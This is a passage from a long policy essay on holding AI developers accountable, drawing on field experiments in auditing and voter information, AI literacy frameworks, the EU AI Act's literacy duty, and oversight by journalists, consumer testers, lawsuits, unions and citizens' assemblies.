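Voters can punish politicians. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do so when told how their representatives have performed. For the project, called Metaketa I, independent teams planned seven trials in six countries and agreed on how to combine the results before seeing any data. The Indian trial fell through, leaving six trials. In one of the Ugandan trials, voters received text messages about the quality of their local government.

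Dunning and colleagues found no evidence overall that these campaigns affected how people voted. *Metaketa I*, a summary from EGAP, the research network behind the trials, shows that support for incumbents barely changed whether the news was good or bad. The advance agreement prevented the teams from publishing only their successes. The trials tested typical non-partisan campaigns, though, so a bigger scandal or a more trusted messenger might still change votes. Information is more likely to matter when it surprises voters and concerns something they care about and can blame on a particular politician.

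Politicians may also change their behaviour before anyone votes. Raffler and colleagues cite a study by Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch in which Ugandan politicians performed better when voters were going to receive information about their work, but only in competitive constituencies, where politicians had more to fear from better-informed voters.

Results were more encouraging in Brazil, where professional auditors supplied the information. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery and published audits of how they had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) that voters were less likely to re-elect mayors whose audits revealed corruption, especially where local radio could spread the news. A later study by Ferraz, Finan and Eric Avis found that being audited reduced subsequent corruption by about 8%, mostly because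 officials feared legal action rather than losing elections.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors can fail too, especially when they depend on the organisation they are inspecting. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a client by reporting a violation. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

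The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

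Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, not the auditors' skill or character. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reductions came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

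The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a common pool. Repeat measurements might have deterred a good deal of lying even if the factories had kept paying the auditors. It is still reasonable to conclude from the experiment, as people often do, that auditors should not take money from the companies they audit.

More frequent inspections don't by themselves guarantee much better compliance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled how often Gujarat's regulator inspected some factories, but compliance rose only slightly. They suggest that the extra inspections, which went to randomly chosen factories, found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own targeted visits did.

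### How far AI companies resemble roads, clinics and factories

These experiments suggest that monitoring works best when people can see the result, compare it with a clear standard and get those who fall short punished. If auditors do the monitoring, their income should not depend on a favourable report. Researchers did not vary each condition separately, so this is an interpretation of the pattern across trials.

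The users who wanted GPT-4o back and the residents who voted against data centres had a personal stake, as did the Indonesian workers who had lost wages. Safety testing is more like the gravel in the road, because each person gains only a little from it and most people can't tell when a developer has done too little. Teaching them that safety tests matter would not solve either problem.

The Ugandan report cards and the Gujarat audits both relied on existing standards, such as legal limits on factory emissions. Most of the risks that AI models pose have no comparable numerical limit, so developers have more room to dispute a bad finding. They can also blame users for misusing a model or deployers for setting it up badly, much as health workers could blame missing supplies.

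A village head also has far more reason to worry about what villagers think than a developer's chief executive has to worry about what users think. The head lives among about 2,500 adults, who may know which official took the money and can vote for someone else. A developer's users live in many countries and don't elect its managers. Hundreds of millions of strangers are also probably much more tempted than Javanese villagers were to leave the monitoring to others.

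AI developers are easier to check in some ways. Raffler and colleagues describe Uganda as semi-authoritarian, and people there may have feared that complaining about a clinic would look like opposing the government. People in richer democracies can usually complain more safely, and to stronger courts and regulators. There are also only a few leading developers, so a government could afford to audit all of them, whereas auditing every Indonesian village project would take thousands of visits. But a small industry may support only a few qualified evaluators. Assigning them at random would then give less protection than it did in Gujarat, because each evaluator would soon meet the same developers again.

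Timing may be the most serious difference. Olken's engineers could dig up a finished road to find out how much material was missing, and officials could be made to return the money. An audit that finds a dangerous fault after a model's release may come too late to prevent the harm, and a developer that has published the model for anyone to download can't take back the copies.

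## Who designs AI literacy programmes, and whether they displace regulation

AI developers fund some of the teaching meant to help the public check their power. In Gujarat, auditors were much more lenient with factories that chose and paid them, so it is reasonable to ask whether AI literacy courses leave out material their sponsors would find inconvenient. Some critics worry more broadly that companies and governments promote education because it is easier than regulation.

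### What developers pay for

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced a training academy that three AI developers would fund. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years. OpenAI promised $10 million over the same period, including $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic gave $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, so the companies' contributions come to less than $60 per teacher.

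The terms give the union considerable protection. That autumn, the Associated Press reported that educators would design and lead the courses, that the union would own the materials, and that the training would cover tools from several companies. The National Education Association, a larger union, accepted $325,000 from Microsoft on the same conditions. The sponsors therefore can't choose the instructors, unlike the Gujarat factories, which could choose their auditors. But a union that wants its grant renewed has some reason to avoid criticising its sponsors, and a developer benefits when 400,000 teachers become comfortable with chatbots, whatever else the lessons cover.

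Microsoft has pledged more than $4 billion over five years to schools, colleges and non-profits, partly in cash and partly in its own AI and cloud technology. Civic teaching has far less money. The $2 million for Data & Society's AI Civics programme is less than a tenth of what the three developers promised the teachers' academy.

### How much official frameworks cover governance

Governments and international bodies publish AI literacy frameworks, which set out what courses should cover. Lund and Teel examined four frameworks: one from a university, one from the US Department of Labor, one from UNESCO, and one published jointly by the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They concluded that all four train people to be careful users of AI. They found "no substantive treatment" of how people can take part in governing AI, or of the politics of training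 data.

Their claim fits the American framework well. *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026), issued in February as voluntary guidance, has five content areas: how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its outputs and how to use it responsibly. It comes closest to teaching workers to challenge anyone when it mentions knowing "how to report issues" if people misuse AI, for instance for plagiarism or impersonation. Workers learn to follow their employer's AI policy but not how to influence it. The omission isn't surprising, because the department wrote the framework for job training.

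The claim is less accurate for the European framework, partly because Lund and Teel relied on a World Economic Forum (2025) article about the draft. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people commented on that draft before the final version came out in June 2026.

The final AILit Framework describes 19 competences for school pupils and covers the politics of training data. Pupils learn that datasets may include copyrighted work and data obtained without consent, and that "unequal global conditions" shape how people build AI. In one advanced activity, they research how data centres affect different communities and identify policies for responsible development. In another, they discuss how an institution's choices about AI might benefit some groups at the expense of others.

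Pupils learn much less about how to change any of this. The statement that AI systems "should be understood, audited and regulated" appears under only one of the 19 competences. In the activities for that competence, pupils suggest improvements to classroom tools, plan a system that predicts demand for library books, and design health alerts for people with asthma. None of the framework's activities involves finding a regulator, making a complaint or responding to a consultation.

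UNESCO's *AI Competency Framework for Students* (2024) goes furthest. One of its 12 competencies includes the legal obligations of AI creators and suppliers, another concerns citizenship, and a third, for the most advanced students, includes reviewing and adapting AI regulations. Lund and Teel therefore understate what it covers. But UNESCO wrote it for nearly 200 countries, so national curricula would have to supply the practical details, such as which authority takes complaints.

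Lund and Teel argue that the omissions occur because the institutions that produce AI literacy curricula are typically the ones that create AI systems. These public bodies don't create AI systems, though the European framework has some links to industry. According to the German edition, OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the non-profit CodeAI managed the project and its drafting, with funding from the European Commission. The expert group included someone from the computer maker Lenovo until March 2025. CodeAI was formerly Code.org, whose donors have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

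None of this shows that a company influenced the text. A simpler explanation is that complaint procedures differ between countries and that education ministries avoid lessons that look like campaigning. The gap could still spread to many classrooms. In 2029, PISA, the OECD's international comparison of 15-year-olds, will test media and AI literacy for the first time, and the framework will contribute to that test. Countries that want a good score will have a reason to teach what it covers.

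Some university frameworks also cover civic or collective action. At the highest level of Clemson University's *AI literacy framework*, students create strategies for civic engagement, policy discussion or community education. The *AI Agency Framework* from Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving covers the business models behind AI and how people can act collectively or through others acting on their behalf.

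### Article 4 of the EU's AI Act

The best-known legal duty to teach AI literacy concerns staff, not the public. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their employees and others operating AI systems on their behalf.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty as part of the AI Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations, explains that under the proposal the Commission and member states would only have had to encourage companies to teach their staff. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026, voting 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that kept the duty in a softer form, as its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records.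 Parliament also wanted the Commission and member states to support AI literacy in the wider population.

Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The new version has been in force since 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, notes that deployers of high-risk systems have more specific training duties. The Omnibus postponed those duties until at least December 2027.

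The final Article 4, which the Bundesnetzagentur quotes in full, omits Parliament's clause on the wider population. Member states and the Commission have to help companies fulfil their duty, and the European AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, has to recommend common objectives for that work. Only Recital 20 covers everyone else. In the version that Springlex reproduces, the Board should support the Commission in promoting public awareness of AI's benefits and risks and of people's rights. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, so a government that taught the general public nothing about AI would not be breaking Article 4.

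### The argument that education displaces regulation

*The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), by the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, makes the general case against relying on individuals. It distinguishes the "i-frame", which treats a problem as something individuals can fix by behaving differently, from the "s-frame", which seeks to change the system of rules and incentives in which they act. Chater and Loewenstein had promoted individual remedies, but came to think that these usually achieve little and draw attention and support away from systemic reform. Companies that would lose from reform therefore have a reason to encourage individual remedies. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the idea of a personal "carbon footprint", which directs people's attention to their own emissions.

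Data & Society makes a similar argument about AI literacy, based on Anuli Akanegbu's research in Atlanta. Government and industry there failed to specify which AI skills workers needed, which Akanegbu calls "strategic abstraction". On this account, the vagueness shifts responsibility for joblessness from the conditions that make good jobs hard to find to a mainly Black workforce. Data & Society thinks media literacy had much the same effect by treating disinformation as the fault of individual social media users.

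The American framework partly supports this. The Department of Labor acknowledges that workers may fear for their jobs, and responds that AI literacy can help them work alongside AI and advance their careers. It also says workers "remain responsible" for what they produce with AI tools. That is sensible advice, but none of the framework's five content areas covers what a developer is responsible for when its product is faulty.

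Blaming workers is different from weakening regulation, though. Education would displace regulation only if offering it made voters or politicians less willing to support strict rules.

### Experiments on crowding out

The most direct evidence comes from climate policy. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein ran six experiments in which people considered a carbon tax, alone or together with a "nudge", a measure that steers people's choices without restricting them. The nudge was to enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. People supported the tax less when the nudge was also available, including in an experiment with people involved in policymaking.

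Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they told participants how little it would achieve, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and participants still liked the nudge. An AI literacy course might avoid the same problem by being frank about what users can't do for themselves.

*Costly Distractions* (2023), a working paper by Hagmann, Chater, Loewenstein and a colleague, is closer to AI literacy than research on nudges is, because it included awareness campaigns. In two experiments with 1,800 people, some participants learned about policies aimed at individuals and others about systemic policies such as taxes. The first group was more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem, and to donate to an organisation that educates people rather than one that seeks systemic reform. But the experiments compared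 the two groups with each other, so reading about taxes may have changed people's views as much as reading about campaigns did.

Other researchers have found less displacement. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber concluded in *Moderating Spillover* (2021) that focusing on people's own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies, led by Alexander Maki, found that encouraging one green behaviour had almost no average effect on support for environmental policy. Displacement therefore seems to depend on circumstances, and is probably most likely when people believe the easier measure will solve the problem.

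Education can also raise demand for rules, depending on what it covers. For *Fighting Climate Change: International Attitudes Toward Climate Policies*, Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Stefanie Stantcheva and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries and randomly assigned some of them to watch short videos. Information about the effects of climate change did little to increase support for climate policies. Explaining how the policies worked and who would benefit increased it more. If AI is similar, a lesson on how an audit law works would raise support for regulation more than a lesson on AI's dangers. The survey measured what people said soon after watching, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

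Tobacco education offers a comparison between an industry's lessons and those of its critics. A foundation created by the 1998 tobacco settlement ran the "truth" campaign, which told American teenagers how tobacco companies had behaved. Philip Morris ran its own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke". *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly et al., 2002) found that teenagers who had seen the "truth" advertisements had more negative attitudes to tobacco, while those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were more open to smoking. The teenagers were not assigned to campaigns at random, so the comparison can't prove that the advertisements caused the difference. But it suggests that people who worry about education displacing regulation should look at who writes the lessons and what is in them.

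Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI literacy course changes people's support for regulating developers, and governments' actions are ambiguous evidence of whether education displaces regulation. The US administration published its AI literacy framework about two months after President Trump signed the order against state AI laws. The administration wanted fewer state rules anyway, for reasons unrelated to education, so the timing fits displacement but doesn't establish it. In Europe, the Omnibus both weakened the duty to teach staff about AI and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, so the EU did not trade one for the other. As Cuatrecasas explains, the same law also sets out the Commission's AI Office's powers to carry out on-site inspections and impose fines.

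The sponsors of AI literacy disagree about regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both fund the teachers' academy, but OpenAI's president and Anthropic back opposing super PAC networks. Whether a developer funds teacher training is therefore a poor guide to what regulation it wants.

### What a civic curriculum would contain

A civic curriculum would teach people how to use particular procedures, most of which already exist. Four of the most useful are:

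| Procedure | What people would learn | When to teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Which authority deals with the problem, what evidence to keep, how to appeal | When someone has a problem with an AI system |
| Public procurement | When a contract is up for renewal, how to request the documents, who votes on it | A few weeks before the vote |
| Consultations | Where drafts appear, how to comment on a specific clause | While the consultation is open |
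| Local permits | How to find a data centre application, how to register to speak at the hearing | Before the hearing |

The details matter because a complaint to the wrong body usually achieves nothing. In the EU, anyone can complain free of charge to a data protection authority about how a developer has used their personal data. They can go to court if the authority hasn't told them the complaint's progress or outcome within three months. People can also complain to a national authority about breaches of the AI Act. But the Act's specific complaint procedure for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, is for companies that build products on them. A good lesson would point out this gap instead of implying that there is a procedure for every grievance.

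People also have more influence in consultations when they know how the process works. US federal agencies have to respond to significant points raised about a proposed rule, but they don't count comments as votes. A union or parents' group could learn in an hour that one comment identifying a flaw in a definition can have more effect than a thousand copies of a form letter.

Procurement may be the easiest place for beginners to start, because the decision is local and the buyer can refuse to sign. Parents could ask whether a supplier may train its models on pupils' work, whether the school can switch the system off, and whether the supplier must report security failures. These questions mainly check the deployer, but if many districts insisted on the same contract clause, the developer would have a reason to offer it to everyone.

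Data & Society plans to build its materials around local decisions like these. It hopes to work with libraries on local government's use of AI, and with parents and students on school district policies and purchases. It will also train other trainers and publish each set of materials for anyone to adapt. The local focus makes sense because a national textbook can't include the date of a town's next planning meeting. But it makes civic teaching expensive to spread, since somebody in each place has to find the dates, names and rules and keep them up to date. The Ugandan report cards were expensive for the same reason.

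### Evidence from civics lessons

AI Civics is too new for anyone to know whether it works. Older research on civics lessons gives some idea of what to expect.

Teaching principles alone may not increase support for them. Donald Green and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned more than 1,000 students in 59 American high-school classrooms either to extra lessons on constitutional rights or to ordinary civics classes. The students who took the extra lessons learned more about civil liberties but did not support them any more strongly. A course explaining why AI needs oversight could likewise add to students' knowledge without increasing their support for oversight.

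Practical help at the right moment has a better record. *I Will Register and Vote, If You Teach Me How* (2016), by Elizabeth Bennion and David Nickerson, reports an experiment with about 25,000 students on 16 American college campuses. In randomly chosen classes, a professor or student gave a short presentation on voter registration and helped people register on the spot. Official records showed that this raised registration by about six percentage points and turnout by 2.6 points. The effect is modest, but the presentations were cheap.

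Longer programmes with a lot of practice may achieve more. Students at Democracy Prep, a network of American charter schools, visit legislators, attend public meetings and campaign to get people to vote. Brian Gill and colleagues (2018) used the schools' admission lotteries to estimate that attending raised voter registration by about 16 percentage points and voting by about 12. The estimates are imprecise, and because they reflect years at a distinctive school, they don't show which part of the programme worked.

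Voting is also easier to teach than most of the procedures in a civic AI curriculum. People already know elections exist, each one has a fixed date, and officials have to count every valid vote. To complain about a developer, a person has to identify the right authority, explain a technical problem and perhaps wait months for an answer, and the authority may decide not to act.

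## Journalists, consumer groups, lawyers and citizens' assemblies

Someone who cannot write a good complaint about an AI developer can still tell a reporter, a union official or a lawyer what happened. Intermediaries like these are people and organisations that investigate, interpret or act on the public's behalf. They reduce how much each citizen has to know, but most of them depend on someone telling them about the problem.

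### Police patrols and fire alarms

The standard account of this kind of oversight is *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it creates procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, complain and seek a remedy, and it looks into the cases they raise. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which take less of its time and effort and direct its attention to conduct that voters object to. They were responding to critics who thought Congress was neglecting its duty because it patrolled so little.

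To inspect a developer themselves, people would have to understand its safety tests. To raise an alarm, they only have to recognise a harm and know where to report it, and most of them don't even have to do that. If a fault harms $n$ people and each has an independent chance $r$ of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is:

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

But an intermediary may ignore a single report and want to see a pattern. The table is based on the assumption that one victim in a thousand reports the fault.

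| People harmed | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 56% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97% |

These figures are invented, but they suggest that knowing where to report matters about as much as recognising the harm. If the 5,000 victims in the second row split their reports at random among five organisations, the chance that at least one of them gets five reports falls from 56% to about 2%.

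Alarms have two weaknesses. People can't report a harm they can't see, which is why no member of the public raised the alarm about the Medicare breach. People who raise alarms may also exaggerate, or want to damage a competitor. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) returned to the distinction to examine what legislators can learn from each kind of oversight. Somebody has to check whether an alarm is justified, and for AI that is often a journalist.

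### Journalists and whistleblowers

Late on 27 October 2026, a user of the social network Bluesky posted a screenshot of Google's AI Mode, the chatbot built into its search engine, declining to say who won the 2020 US presidential election. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) describes how reporters then tested Google's chatbots. TheWrap asked Google's separate Gemini app, which correctly named Joe Biden. Ars Technica routed its connection through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada and got direct answers from AI Mode. A Fast Company reporter in the UK also got the right answer, until she made her connection appear to come from the US.

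Within two days, the press had narrowed the fault to one product in one country. The person who started this didn't need technical knowledge to notice that the answer was odd and post it. Google called the fault a technical gap, but as Molloy points out, nobody outside the company can check that. Reporters can establish what a product does by using it, but they usually need an insider to find out why.

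One insider's documents can lead a company to change its practices. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice within about a week. Customers could not have discovered these agreements, which had probably discouraged other employees from speaking out.

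A newspaper can't compel a company to answer questions or hand over documents, so it depends on sources who may be risking their careers. California's SB 53 now protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, but it mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Readers can't check what an unnamed source says, so they have to rely on the publication's reputation.

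Journalists' reports can still help other intermediaries, such as lawyers. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, and Mother Jones published two reports about her conversations with it that autumn. Victims and their families were already suing OpenAI, which wanted the chat logs kept secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California refused to keep them secret, partly because press coverage had already made many of the conversations public.

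### A test of chatbots on voting questions

Consumer groups can look for problems without waiting for someone to raise an alarm. They buy or borrow products, run the same tests on each and publish the results, so they act as a police patrol made up of outsiders. This kind of testing suits AI because anyone can question a chatbot, and because the results show how often it is wrong. A voter who asks a chatbot about an election deadline sees only one answer, and if it is wrong, may find out only after missing the deadline.

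Before the November 2026 midterms, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to test seven AI services. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe how the testers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and used them to ask about every candidate in 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

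In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The more serious figure is 5.9%, the share that could have made someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. The services differed greatly:

| Service | Answers about voting that were wrong or out of date |
|---|---|
| Claude | 1 in 3 |
| Copilot | 1 in 4 |
| ChatGPT | 1 in 10 |

Assuming all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. A voter could have avoided many of the errors by switching services, without learning anything about how chatbots work. The testers also asked some questions in Spanish. The services failed to answer 32% of the Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

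*Innovating for the Public Good* isn't entirely neutral, because its questions about political attacks covered only attacks on Democratic candidates. This matters little for the error rates on voting, because a registration deadline is the same whoever asks about it, and other testers found similar problems. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships meant to supply reliable election information. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found that chatbots were inconsistent about sending voters to official election websites, though the centre also says their factual accuracy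 has improved.

Testers sometimes find faults that even careful users would miss. In October the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted making up survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found that the firm's figures had reached AI services' answers about 15 races. A voter who checked the source would have found a real website with realistic numbers, which major poll aggregators had also accepted. One of those aggregators exposed the fraud by investigating the firm's raw data.

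A consumer group can embarrass a company, help customers choose and give regulators evidence, but by itself it cannot force the company to do anything. It also tests only what the company has released, so none of these tests could have shown how an unreleased agent behaves inside OpenAI's own systems.

### What private lawsuits can force into the open

Unlike reporters and testers, lawyers in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other side and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. If the other side refuses, a judge can order it to comply. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in late 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

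The Tumbler Ridge cases show that a lawsuit can add to a company's voluntary explanation. OpenAI says its systems flagged the killer's account months before the attack and staff banned it, but her activity did not meet its threshold for calling the police. The plaintiffs allege that some staff wanted to alert the police and company leaders overruled them. CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with the researcher Caio Machado, says that OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public. The company has since changed its criteria for contacting the police, under pressure from the Canadian government. Machado points out that it could change them back and no independent body can review its decisions under the pledge.

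Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims in September. British Columbia's government has since brought its own suit, and obtained the chat logs only by suing. The December ruling orders their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The release tells the public what ChatGPT said, but not yet whether OpenAI is liable. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company wants the cases dismissed because it thinks they belong in British Columbia. The province's premier, David Eby, says OpenAI walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

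Many other suits concern people who used ChatGPT themselves. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five new private complaints on 13 and 14 October. One, over OpenAI's collection of children's data, is a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position. Tech Justice Law, a campaigning law group, brought the other four with partner firms. It had already filed a dozen, many of which California has combined into a single proceeding. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another case in which parents allege that ChatGPT planned their daughter's withdrawal from the medicine that controlled her seizures.

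In these cases the first evidence often comes from the family, because a chatbot keeps a record of what it told the user. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, found the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The victims in Tumbler Ridge had no such record, since they weren't the ones using the chatbot.

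Copyright cases are further along. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers who claim rights in 10.8 million works were waiting in November for a ruling that could decide much of their case without a trial. Ontario's appeal court has let Canadian news organisations sue OpenAI in the province instead of in the US (The Canadian Press, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026).

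The largest settlement so far also concerns copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated copies it had downloaded. The judge had ruled that training a model on the books was lawful but keeping a pirated library was not. The settlement therefore did not stop Anthropic from training on books it bought.

Settlements can also end disclosure. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' claims that chatbots had harmed their children, and kept the terms private. A family is entitled to settle, even though the public then learns less than it would from a trial.

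A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who has suffered a recognisable injury, can connect it to the company and can find a lawyer willing to take the case. These requirements favour cases about deaths, and copyright claims that cover hundreds of thousands of books. If a developer cuts its safety testing short, nobody can sue it for damages until someone is injured as a result.

### The Hollywood writers' agreement

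Unions bargain before the harm happens. In 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Their three-year agreement with the studios included these terms:

- A studio can't treat AI as a writer, or use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- It can't require a writer to use AI software such as ChatGPT, though a writer may do so if the studio consents.
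- It has to tell a writer if any material it provides came from AI.
- It has to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how it uses or plans to use AI.

The third term requires the studio to declare AI-generated text, so writers don't have to detect it themselves, which they might do badly. A writer who suspects that a studio has broken the agreement needs to know little more than whom to call, because the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator, whose decision binds the company.

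This agreement mostly checks deployers. The studios and the union left open whether companies may train AI on writers' scripts, the question that matters most to developers. The agreement covered Amazon and Apple, which both develop AI, but only as employers of writers. Few other workers could copy the strategy. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, and most of those could not stop an industry's production for five months.

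### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly finds out what a few dozen or a few hundred people think after they have had time to learn about an issue, which is more manageable than assessing what the whole public knows. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually so that the group matches the population by age, sex and education. Members hear from experts, question them, discuss the issue in small groups and then vote or write recommendations.

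Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported one of the earlier trials on AI in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Two juries of 18 people each spent five days in 2019 considering AI systems that were either more accurate or easier to explain. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. An opinion poll with a single question about "explainable AI" would probably not have produced such a useful answer.

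The UK's data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, used their conclusions in guidance on explaining AI decisions. It published the guidance in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, a research organisation. The guidance is advice to organisations and creates no new duties.

Taiwan came closer to a binding result. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people for an online assembly on AI and false information, including adverts that used deepfakes of famous people. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify who is paying for adverts. Scams were already a major political issue, so the government might have acted without the assembly. The law applies to platforms that carry the adverts, not to the developers whose models can make the deepfakes.

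Deliberation can change opinions far more than a typical lesson does. The largest changes come from an experiment on subjects other than AI, America in One Room, which brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%. James Fishkin and colleagues found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that participants' voting still differed from a comparison group's about a year later. But flying 500 people to a hotel and giving them briefings and moderators costs far more per person than a course, and other voters learn nothing unless they hear about the result.

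Small assemblies are also poor at measuring what the public thinks. With 36 members, the 95% margin of error on a vote is about 16 percentage points, even if everyone the organisers invite accepts. Most people don't accept, and in Taiwan about one in 450 of those who received the text message took part. An assembly's reasons are therefore usually more informative than its exact vote.

### Assemblies that companies commission

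Developers have run similar exercises on their own products. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them online. The resulting "public constitution" overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. An experimental model that Anthropic trained on the public version showed less social bias than a comparable model trained on the company's own rules, and was about as capable. Anthropic took one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, for Claude 3, which it released in 2024.

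The participants voted without experts or discussion, so this was closer to a large survey than an assembly. Meta's version involved more deliberation. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots online. Majorities thought it was acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans and to use people's past conversations, as long as they told users.

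Critics raise a strong objection that none of these results bind the companies. Anthropic could pick one principle and leave the rest, and nobody could appeal. Both companies also chose the question, and neither asked participants whether it should delay a model or open its safety tests to outsiders, which are the decisions that most need a check. Under Bovens's definition, this is consultation rather than accountability.

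The exercises still have some value. A thousand strangers got a line into the rules of a widely used product, which is more direct influence than most voters have. A company could easily make its exercise much stronger by promising in advance to publish the recommendations and a reason for each one it rejects.

### Money, access and people who don't complain

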